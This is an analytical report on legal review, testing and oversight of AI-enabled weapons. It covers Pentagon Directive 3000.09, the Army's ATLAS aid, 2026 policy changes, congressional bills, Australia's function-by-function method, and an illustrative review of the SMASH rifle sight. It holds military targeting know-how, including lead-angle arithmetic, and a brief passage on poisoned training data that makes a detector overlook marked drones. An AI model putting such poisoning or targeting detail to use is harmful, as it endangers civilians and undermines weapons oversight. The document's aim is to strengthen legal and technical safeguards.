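Lawyers in each service conduct the legal review, usually under the Judge Advocate General, the senior uniformed lawyer of the Army, Navy or Air Force. Parks's shotgun review came out of this system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of Directive 3000.09, restates the duty to review for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The heads of the military departments must have lawyers review any intended purchase or modification, and the review must address "all applicable domestic and international law". That wording gives reviewers good grounds to consider the rules on distinction and precautions as well as weapons bans, although they must still decide how thoroughly to examine them.

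Testing has a developmental stage, in which engineers check whether the design meets its specification, and an operational stage, in which ordinary troops use the equipment in conditions meant to resemble combat. The services run most of the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. Congress created the director's post in 1983 to get judgments independent of the people buying the weapons.

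The senior review covers only some autonomous weapons. Before formal development, a project needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them. The approving officials confirm that a legal review exists but do not conduct one. They make a policy decision, and could reject a weapon that lawyers had found lawful.

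| Check | Who carries it out | When | Fire-control aid, human fires | Separate target-recommendation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Service lawyers | Before purchase or modification | Yes, as part of the weapon | Unclear |
| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | The services, with Pentagon oversight | During development, before fielding and after changes | Yes | Probably not |
| Senior review | Three senior officials | Before development and before fielding | No | No |

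### Autonomous and semi-autonomous

The department defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, which the department calls operator-supervised systems.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may by itself find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer a missile in its final seconds, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select the target. These functions include nearly everything that a machine-learning fire-control aid does.

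The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by how the department intends it to behave. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and reportedly could complete a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The same aircraft could therefore belong in either category, depending on its settings and operating procedures. The department partly anticipated this by counting a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous. But somebody has to decide whether a capability that the maker has built in and the user has disabled is a "mode".

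The 2023 text explicitly says that a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify as a "specific target group." An operator therefore can't tell a drone to destroy any T-72 it finds and call the drone semi-autonomous. Just Security understates this exclusion when it suggests that the department's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, only imply that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad.

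Just Security raises a better objection with the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a human chose. A learned recognition model adds to the uncertainty, because it was probably trained to recognise tanks in general and cannot distinguish the ones that were in the formation from any others.

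For both categories, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, but it gives an engineer designing a sight very little guidance.

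### The flow chart and the exemptions

The department had a senior review in its 2012 directive as well, but project offices did not always know how to start one. A specialist who spoke to Breaking Defense credited the 2023 revision with supplying the mechanics. These include the working group and a one-page flow chart, which sends a project past the senior review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

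- Is the weapon intended for use only as a semi-autonomous system, or is it close enough to one that the officials have already approved?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends installations or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and does it fire only at objects?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against objects?
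- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against objects?

A gun that selects people as targets by itself fits none of the exemptions, even if it is purely defensive. It needs approval, but the department has not banned it. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

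The department's acquisition rules must require programme offices to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. For weapons that do need senior review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the duties to test and to conduct a legal review remain.

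### What the senior officials verify

At the first review point, the officials look mainly at design and plans. They verify that operators will be able to exercise judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, will stop or request further input. The design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The project also needs plans for realistic testing and for meeting the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI, as well as a preliminary legal review.

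By the fielding review, trials must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Operators must have training that explains the system's limits and an interface they can understand. The officials also verify that lawyers have completed the legal review and that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures. The monitoring requirement is the most valuable one for a machine-learning system because it is effectively a duty to watch for distribution shift.

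An early review also suits learned systems, but the department's early review can come fairly late. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. By then, a team may well have collected its images and trained a working prototype. The directive requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not tell the officials to examine the training set.

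### ATLAS and the gunner's trigger

The Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, is an example of a semi-autonomous machine-learning targeting aid. In February 2019 the Army published a notice inviting companies to an industry day about it. The Army wanted to connect computer vision and machine learning to the fire control of ground combat vehicles so that crews could acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as they could manually.

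The notice referred to autonomous target acquisition, and press reports soon described a plan for robot tanks. The Army then amended the notice to state that all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not represent a change in policy. Army officials explained that the software would find possible targets and alert the gunner, who would judge whether they were hostile and operate the switch that fires the gun.

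The directive then in force, issued by the Department of Defense (2012) and amended in May 2017, also let semi-autonomous weapons proceed without the senior review. Citing it was accurate but less reassuring than it may have sounded. The directive required testing and a design that left room for human judgment, but it did not require any of the senior approvals for ATLAS if the system worked as the officials described.

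The Army changed "Automated" in ATLAS's full name to "Aided" and reportedly had a prototype in trials by 2020. There is no obvious public record that it fielded a system under that name, and it does not seem to have published a legal review or error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the programme ended because the recognition software fell short of expectations or whether the work continued in later vehicle projects.

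Under the 2023 text, nobody outside the service that wants a system like ATLAS has to verify that its design accounts for risks to non-targets. The directive does not require a preliminary legal review before development, though a service's own rules may. The service still has to monitor for changes that call for more testing, but before soldiers get the aid, no senior official has to confirm that this monitoring exists and covers the data going into the model.

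The exemption has a sensible rationale: the Pentagon buys too many sights, seekers and trackers for three of its most senior officials to examine each one, and a gunner who selects the target can catch some of the software's mistakes. How many the gunner catches depends on what the gunner sees and for how long. The Army wanted ATLAS to cut the time for an engagement to a third. This wouldn't affect the gunner's judgment if it only reduced the time spent scanning empty hillsides, but it would weaken the human check if it also reduced the time spent studying a potential target. The system would still count as semi-autonomous, because the directive classifies weapons by who makes the decision, regardless of how much that person knows independently of the model.

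### Software that is not part of a weapon

ATLAS at least falls under the directive, because a fire-control aid is part of the weapon it serves. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, or autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This exclusion probably applies to software on a headquarters computer that proposes targets for others to attack. If so, the software is not subject to the directive's testing rules or senior review, though other Pentagon rules on software and AI may still apply.

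*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes closing this gap by treating software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal addresses the source of the danger, because a wrong entry on a target list can kill people however carefully a crew aims. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 article on the Washington news site NOTUS, notes that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the war there. The military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Such an error occurs well before anyone handles a weapon, whatever part software played in this case.

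A definition wide enough to classify every map display as a weapon would overwhelm reviewers, because militaries use the same platforms to plan logistics and track their own troops. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that nominate or rank targets.

### Testing and retesting

For a fire-control aid with a human firing, the testing rules matter most. They apply regardless of how the service buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon's central test offices have chosen to oversee it. Trials must show that the system works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of parts that each worked as designed.

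The department adds two requirements for systems that use AI. Developmental and operational tests must verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", and testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. The robustness requirement depends on the design document, so a model that fails in fog may satisfy it if the document doesn't mention fog. Britain's JSP 936 is more specific and includes rules on keeping verification data separate from training data. The American directive leaves such practices to guidance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

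The directive also does not set an acceptable error rate. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to ensure that minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are developed. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never firing. This is the trade-off between false alarms and missed targets from the invented truck test, and someone in the programme has to decide how many of each to accept.

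The term "unintended engagement" fits targeting aids poorly. The department defines it as the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. If an aid labels a farmer's truck as military and the gunner believes the label and destroys the truck, he has in one sense hit what he meant to hit. A sensible tester would still count this as a failure, because no commander intended to attack farmers, but a programme office that wanted a better score could argue that the engagement was intended.

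After the first round of operational testing, the services must test to make sure that further changes have not degraded critical safety features. The procedure relies on operating states, which describe what the system is doing at a given moment. An aid might have states for searching, tracking and alerting. Testers look for new states and study how the system behaves in each. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the test director may order a new operational test of the whole system.

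This works well for conventional software, where a new feature usually creates a new state or a new path between states. Retraining a recognition model can leave those states and paths unchanged. The aid still searches, tracks and alerts in the same order, but it now finds more camouflaged tanks and also flags more school buses. A team that looked only for new states would miss this problem. The general duty to test "any further changes" covers such an update, provided that testers treat recognition accuracy as a critical safety feature and repeat the recognition trials.

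### Fewer people in the test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for these trials, directs much of the retesting and approves the test plans of major programmes. In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. The official reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed efforts to equip the forces.

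The cut reduced the number of people who can read a service's test report without having a stake in the weapon. It did not abolish any trials, since the services run those, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated theirs. Losing these independent readers probably matters more for learned systems than for artillery, because judging whether a set of test images represents a future battlefield takes time and specialist knowledge. The office may never have looked closely at small targeting aids anyway, because it concentrates on major programmes and others that it selects.

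Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of it after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, although it cleared the 2023 version for publication.

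In arguing for speed, the administration first complains that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" on the adoption of AI while rivals kept fielding it. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also presents AI as a way to protect American troops and to make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. On this view, delay also harms soldiers and civilians, because they bear the errors of older methods in the meantime.

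Hegseth also cited the war in Ukraine when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Speaking at the Marine base in Quantico, he said the war showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*. He wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to revise equipment together in fast cycles, with more decisions made near the front. The department aims to establish the command by October 2027. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

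An enemy who changes camouflage every month will defeat a model that takes a year to approve, and the 2023 directive itself requires rapid reprogramming. But each update produces a version whose error rates nobody has measured yet. Updating models that quickly takes more testing capacity, or at least much more automated testing, yet the central test office has lost half its staff.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, that host countries might respond by restricting American bases or overflights, and that an adversary who understood this could trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. His six questions covered weapons and also mistaken "targeting recommendations produced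 by AI-enabled decision support systems", a kind of software that the present directive probably leaves out. He requested answers by 26 June. He had heard nothing when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

A defence official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that it has always done so under Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text does not support this. It requires appropriate human judgment, sets out a process for approving weapons that select targets without further human input, and exempts some defensive ones from senior approval. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software, which is sound but incomplete. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the memorandum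 takes the same position and gives no such role to outside regulators. But it is hard to hold a gunner responsible for an error rate that nobody measured, and commanders learn that rate through testing.

Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Reliability serves both soldiers and civilians, but their interests differ over where to set the decision threshold.

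The memorandum also contains measures that could strengthen testing. It orders a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which demands more than meeting the design requirements. Whether these measures help a lawyer reviewing a targeting aid will depend on whether the new methods require error rates under stated conditions.

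### Bills in Congress

The current directive is a policy that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Several senators tried to change that in the summer of 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had drawn attention to the subject. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's bill, and an even larger share of one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, in its draft of the annual defence policy act for 2027.

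According to Liang, the committee's text would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to intervene or stop the systems, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure the systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS adds that the Pentagon would report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

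The incident repository may be the most useful of these for machine-learning aids, because a record of near misses would show testers which scenes their trials left out. It would help with a system like ATLAS only if the final law covers semi-autonomous weapons and gunners report the times they nearly fired at the wrong target.

Critics find other parts of the bills too loose. The Senate text repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds design features to support it, but NOTUS notes that it does not describe what that judgment would involve. A critic of a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole that would probably make the law meaningless. That seems too pessimistic about the testing and record-keeping rules, which would bind the Pentagon whatever the phrase means. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026),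 in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the senators' efforts but see important gaps in civilian protection.

The House version is shorter. It would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave most of the detail to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

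LawAI, a research group on law and AI, reports that the 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Because the requirement applies to AI models, it could cover target-recommendation software that Directive 3000.09 does not.

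## Australia's function-by-function review applied to a computer-vision rifle sight

Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, designed a method for reviewing autonomous weapons function by function, whereas the Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Lawyers and engineers list the system's functions and identify the law that governs each one. They turn that law into measurable requirements, test the system against them, and record the limits within which soldiers may use it. Most of the method also applies to a rifle sight that leaves the firing to a soldier.

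### An extra step in the traditional review

Copeland's *A Functional Approach* (Lieber Institute, 2024) presents the method as an addition to the traditional review, which normally leaves the targeting rules to the commander and the soldier. His doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes that the traditional steps therefore cannot determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful.

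In an earlier article, *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Australian Army lawyers Sanders and Copeland explain the problem using a heavy machine gun as an example. When a soldier aims the gun, the reviewer presumes that the soldier will obey the law, and a state can punish one who does not. When software fires the same gun in self-defence, the reviewer has to examine whether the software can tell civilians from combatants and spare an enemy who is out of the fight. A rifle sight with a recognition model falls between these cases. A soldier still fires, but the reviewer can safely presume obedience to the law only for the tasks the soldier performs.

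Copeland's extra step covers only the functions that the targeting rules regulate. The vehicle that carries a weapon, or the radio that connects it, matters only if it enables or limits one of those functions. For each function, the reviewer should:

- identify the rules of humanitarian law that govern it;
- identify the standard of compliance it must reach;
- describe the operational context in which the system will perform it;
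- obtain the technical and performance data;
- analyse the legal risk in each context of intended use;
- determine how much human control is needed to keep the use lawful;
- confirm which people are responsible;
- identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add legal risk.

This order helps because a reviewer who sets the standard before seeing the test data will find it harder to lower that standard to suit the results. But Copeland leaves states free to design their own process, so a ministry in a hurry could look at the data first.

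Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix. One row might cover the ability to distinguish a civilian object from a military objective, with entries for the data the system needs and for light, distance, obscuration and terrain. In their example, a drone can recognise a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures it. The reviewer can then approve the drone with a distance limit that depends on visibility. Engineers can also use the matrix earlier, when choosing training images.

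The two lawyers also report a proposal by Copeland and Reynolds to test the code first, then run virtual trials, then physical ones. Reading the code works well for functions that programmers wrote as rules, but it reveals little about a trained recognition model, so nearly all the evidence about such a model has to come from the trials.

Goussac and Liivoja support function-by-function review in their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute and would apply it to any military AI, weapon or not. The reviewer would analyse what the product does, find out whether international law regulates those functions "in any way", and then assess whether the product can comply. This avoids much of the argument over whether a targeting aid is a "weapon" or a "means". In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) add a legal basis for the approach, the duty to "ensure respect" in Article 1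 common to the Geneva Conventions. They observe that this duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before fielding, so it fits products that Article 36 may not cover. Buchan reads common Article 1 more narrowly, as a duty to check before fielding. Goussac and Liivoja's reading is more useful for targeting aids, but it rests on a general duty of diligence that does not specify how to conduct a review.

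### Australia's official process

Australia has a diplomatic reason to want reviews to work. It has argued that if states uphold existing law, "there is no need to implement a specific ban" on autonomous weapons for the time being, and it relies on Article 36 reviews to manage the legal risk. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes this position and some domestic dissent. In 2015 a Senate committee was "not convinced" that existing law should be the only control, and thought a separate arms control regime might become necessary.

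In 2018 Australia explained its review process in a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Devitt and Copeland wrote that a thorough review of such a weapon should already compare its expected use with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The function-by-function method gives lawyers a procedure for that comparison.

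By March 2024 the Australian Defence Force had revised its internal guide to legal reviews. Copeland's Lieber Institute article describes the guide's three parts. Part I covers definitions and responsibilities, and Part II takes legal officers through the traditional steps. Part III adds an analysis for new and emerging technology, based on the functional step. An existing weapon that gains an AI component, such as a rifle with a new sight, could go through this analysis after its traditional review.

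The force planned to try out the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended by March 2026. No results seem to be public, which makes it hard to know whether Australian lawyers now use the step routinely or found that it took too long.

Copeland would also have lawyers review a system throughout its life. They would tell designers about the state's obligations at the start, determine whether the weapon is lawful before it is used in war, and monitor its legality in service. Copeland's book on the method, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), includes an early self-assessment, certification for particular environments and operations, and re-review of functions.

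### The expert meetings and the good-practices document

The Australian Defence Force hosted a meeting of experts in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023 to work out how states should review autonomous weapons. To prepare for it, researchers collected what states had written about legal reviews for the UN talks since 2013, and found little development in ten years. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, Lieber Institute, 2024) reports that states diverged mainly over their obligations and their practice. The researchers grouped the submissions into six themes, including the standards a review should apply, the changes that call for a new review and the independence of reviewers, and drew 18 discussion points from them.

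Government representatives, academics, people from industry and organisations such as the ICRC took part in the meeting. They assumed that states would need reviews whatever the UN talks produced. If a new treaty banned some autonomous weapons, someone would have to determine whether a given product fell under the ban, and if it did not, it would still have to comply with existing law. Participants expanded the 18 points into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", a list that Sanders and Cavdarski call "still nascent". According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, participants also concluded that better transparency and information-sharing were the key to getting more states to conduct reviews.

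The participants identified the scope of a review as a challenge, because autonomy belongs to particular functions and states review weapons on different legal grounds. They also left open how much context a reviewer needs, where the review ends and the advice of a legal officer in the field begins, and whether autonomous weapons raise new problems or the same ones that reviewers have always had.

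Copeland chaired the next meeting, held in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent experts. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that government experts spent the first day describing their national practice. The discussion had widened from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Its themes included definitions of key terms, system security, the role industry should play, and the difference between a legal review as a process and as an outcome.

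These are mostly friendly governments that already take reviews seriously, and Wolf and colleagues refer to a community of "like-minded States". This makes candour easier, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of what Israel, Russia, China or Ukraine would accept.

Australia reported back to the UN talks in August 2024 with a working paper on the meetings. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the paper among the talks' documents. The experts met again in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), they shared their national practices and considered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support reviews.

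The governments at the UN talks have agreed on more general terms for reviews. Under their 2023 consensus report, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, reviews should consider a system's technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of targets. A function-by-function review covers all of these, but the consensus text does not require that method.

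Six of the researchers, including Copeland, Goussac, Liivoja and Sanders, then prepared a fuller document, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. Goussac and Liivoja previewed the forthcoming document in their 2025 Lieber Institute article. They would treat legal review as one source of advice alongside technical, operational and ethical advice, but a finding of unlawfulness should override any advice in favour of fielding. They also want states to set the points at which reviews take place in accelerated procurement, where there may be no single moment when the product is finished.

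The document may not have come out. Goussac and Liivoja do not mention it in their July 2026 article, and no final text seems to have been public by early December. The 30 elements from 2023 were meant to develop through further meetings, so the published preview is probably a better guide to the final version than the original list.

### How the SMASH sight works

Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes electronic rifle sights called SMASH. The Israeli army uses them, and the British and US armies and the Indian navy have bought versions, largely to shoot down small drones. These drones are very hard to hit with an ordinary sight because they are small and keep moving while the bullet is in flight.

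The sight mounts on the rifle in place of an ordinary optic. A camera feeds a small computer, which can mark possible targets in the shooter's view. The shooter chooses one and locks the sight onto it. The software then tracks the target, estimates its motion, and calculates where the rifle must point to hit it. The shooter holds down the trigger while bringing the rifle onto that point. A mechanism connected to the trigger prevents the rifle from firing until the software predicts a hit. If the shooter releases the trigger before then, the rifle does not fire.

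In simplified form, a bullet with average speed *v* reaches a target at distance *d* in time *t* = *d*/*v*. In that time, a target crossing at speed *u* moves a distance *ut*, and gravity pulls the bullet down by about ½*gt*². A bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes about 0.19 seconds to reach a drone 150 metres away. If the drone is crossing at 15 metres per second, the shooter must aim 2.8 metres ahead of it and about 17 centimetres high. A 10 per cent error in the drone's estimated speed moves the aim point by 28 centimetres, roughly the width of a small drone.

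Smart Shooter advertises its sights as using computer vision and artificial intelligence, but a reviewer cannot tell from this which functions were trained on examples, and no public specification seems to settle it. Recognising a drone in an image is the most likely learned function, since it is very hard to write rules for. Tracking may also be learned, or it may use older methods that compare one frame with the next. The ballistic calculation needs only physics and ammunition data. A real reviewer should get the supplier to state in writing which functions are learned.

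### An illustrative review of four functions

The following is an illustration, not an actual review of SMASH, and all the figures are invented. It assumes that the detector is a trained model, that the tracker may be one, and that shot timing uses conventional ballistics. The expected use is defending a military base near a town against small drones.

| Function | Rule | Requirement | Test | Possible condition |
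|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Distinction; duty to verify targets | Marks at most 2% of birds, kites and other objects that are not drones | An independent team flies drones and decoys against sky, trees and buildings | A mark on the display never counts as identification |
| Tracking | Distinction; duty to call off an unlawful attack | When objects cross, drops the lock or keeps the right target in 99% of trials | Drones cross each other and pass behind trees | The shooter selects again after any lost lock |
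| Shot timing | Precautions; proportionality | Hits with 80% of shots at up to 150 metres; never fires more than one second after the trigger is squeezed | Live fire at flying targets, with a record of where misses go | No firing towards houses at low angles |
| Shooter's decision | Distinction; precautions; protection of people out of the fight | Soldiers refuse to fire at 90% of wrongly marked objects | Tired soldiers face planted false marks, then repeat the task with an ordinary sight | Use against drones only |

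**Detection.** A missed drone may kill the soldiers below, but the law of targeting does not require an army to find every enemy drone. The legal requirement therefore concerns false marks, and the army sets its own requirement for misses. The reviewer still needs both figures because the same decision threshold affects both.

Even a correct mark shows only that the object is a drone. It could belong to a journalist or an aid agency, and the camera image does not show who owns it. Under the Protocol, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is presumed in case of doubt not to be a military objective. It is arguable whether a consumer quadcopter is such an object. Either way, the sight alone cannot distinguish a civilian object from a military objective, so the display should not use a word like "hostile".

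The reviewer also needs to know who had access to the training images. Goussac and Liivoja warn that a model trained on a manipulated dataset can misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions do not reveal. An enemy who tampered with the images could, for example, make the detector overlook drones with a particular marking. More test flights in good weather would not expose that fault, so the test team would have to look for it deliberately.

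The danger in tracking is that the software starts following a different object from the one the shooter selected. If an enemy drone crosses in front of a civilian one, for example, the lock could move to the civilian drone even though the shooter's choice was lawful. Losing the lock is much less serious, so the requirement allows it. A general tracking score would be the wrong measure, because software might score well by staying locked on to a target, even the wrong one.

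**Shot timing.** An ordinary rifle fires almost as soon as the shooter decides. With a held shot, the shooter squeezes the trigger to let the rifle fire within the next second or so, and the situation may change before it does. A drone flying at 15 metres per second, for example, may move in front of a house. The time limit keeps the shot close in time to the soldier's decision, and the tests should confirm that releasing the trigger always cancels the shot.

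Bullets that miss a drone can travel a couple of kilometres or more and could hit people in a nearby town. A damaged drone carrying explosives may also keep travelling, though not as far. A sight that hits with fewer rounds could reduce the danger to people on the ground, and the reviewer should count this in its favour. The live-fire trial should therefore record the number and direction of rounds fired as well as the hits.

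**The shooter's decision.** A person performs this function, but the sight affects how well they do it. Testers can plant false marks among the true ones and count how often soldiers fire at them. Repeating the task with an ordinary sight shows whether the marks are helping soldiers notice things or leading them to shoot. The soldiers should be tired and under time pressure in both trials.

Limiting the sight to drones removes the hardest legal problem, which is judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked. A model may recognise the shape of a person, but the shape does not show whether that person is a fighter, a farmer with a tool or a soldier trying to surrender. If an enemy drops his weapon after the sight has locked onto him, the tracker will keep following him, and the shooter has to notice and let go of the trigger. The restriction would rule out a use that an army may have had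 in mind when it bought the sight. To use the sight against people, the army would need separate trials that focus much more on these cases.

An order or the software could enforce the restriction. An order depends on soldiers remembering it under stress. A software limit is more reliable, but it depends on the detector identifying drones correctly, and it achieves nothing if the shooter can still manually lock onto any moving object. The reviewer would have to specify which modes the supplier must disable and have someone try to bypass the restriction.

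### Who chooses the pass mark

The table has a figure of 2 per cent for false marks, but no treaty contains that number or a way to derive it. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether there was a "reasonable belief" that a person or object was a lawful target. A judge can apply this standard to one soldier on one day, but it doesn't set how often a machine may be wrong over thousands of occasions, which an engineer needs to know.

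Sanders and Copeland reply that the reviewing state should choose the standard, and may demand more than reasonable belief as a matter of ethics and policy. They accept that the conversion requires judgment, and note that even a review for unnecessary suffering involves both science and art and draws on experts from several fields. States also make this choice without their method, since a lawyer who approves a sight after reading that it "performs well" has accepted some error rate without writing it down.

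This is a good but incomplete reply. A second lawyer or a commander can challenge an explicit 2 per cent, but stating the figure does not make it a legal standard. Two states could follow the same eight elements, choose 2 and 10 per cent, and both report that they had conducted a proper review. Goussac and Liivoja accept this limitation when they describe legal reviews as a "procedural mechanism" that applies existing law and cannot create common standards. In their view, states would have to agree on such standards. The good-practices work could help a little by getting states to publish how they choose a standard, even if they keep the number secret.

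Comparison with soldiers using ordinary sights is the most workable way to choose. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* supports this by arguing against comparing a machine's laboratory reliability directly with a human's. The reviewer could require that soldiers with SMASH fire at no more wrong objects, and send no more stray bullets towards the town, than soldiers with an ordinary sight.

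Soldiers with ordinary sights may hold their fire at distant drones because they expect to miss. If the new sight makes them confident enough to shoot at ten times as many objects, the share of wrong shots could fall while their number rises. The reviewer should look at both figures and decide beforehand which one to judge the sight by.

### Functions that pass separately

Dividing a system into functions makes the review manageable, but the functions affect one another. In the ballistic example, testers might accept a tracker that estimates speed to within 10 per cent, then test the shot timing with exact speeds from their own instruments. Both functions would pass, but together they could miss a small drone because the tracker's permitted error moves the aim point by the drone's whole width.

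The human part makes this harder because conditions that mislead the detector can also mislead the soldier. Suppose the detector marks 2 per cent of the objects that are not drones, and soldiers in a separate trial refuse to fire at 90 per cent of the false marks. A reviewer who multiplies 0.02 by 0.10 would estimate that soldiers fire at 0.2 per cent of such objects. This assumes that the soldiers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. In haze, the detector might mark 8 per cent, and soldiers looking through the same haze might refuse only half the time. They would then fire at 4 per cent, twenty times the reviewer's estimate.

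Proponents can point to the method for a partial answer. Copeland's Lieber Institute article calls for input from several disciplines and for testing functions in realistic scenarios that vary terrain, weather and tactics. Testers would find the problem if their matrix included haze and they measured the detector and the soldiers under the same conditions. Because the review also covers human control and responsibility, the reviewer must consider the person holding the rifle, whom a purely technical test might leave out.

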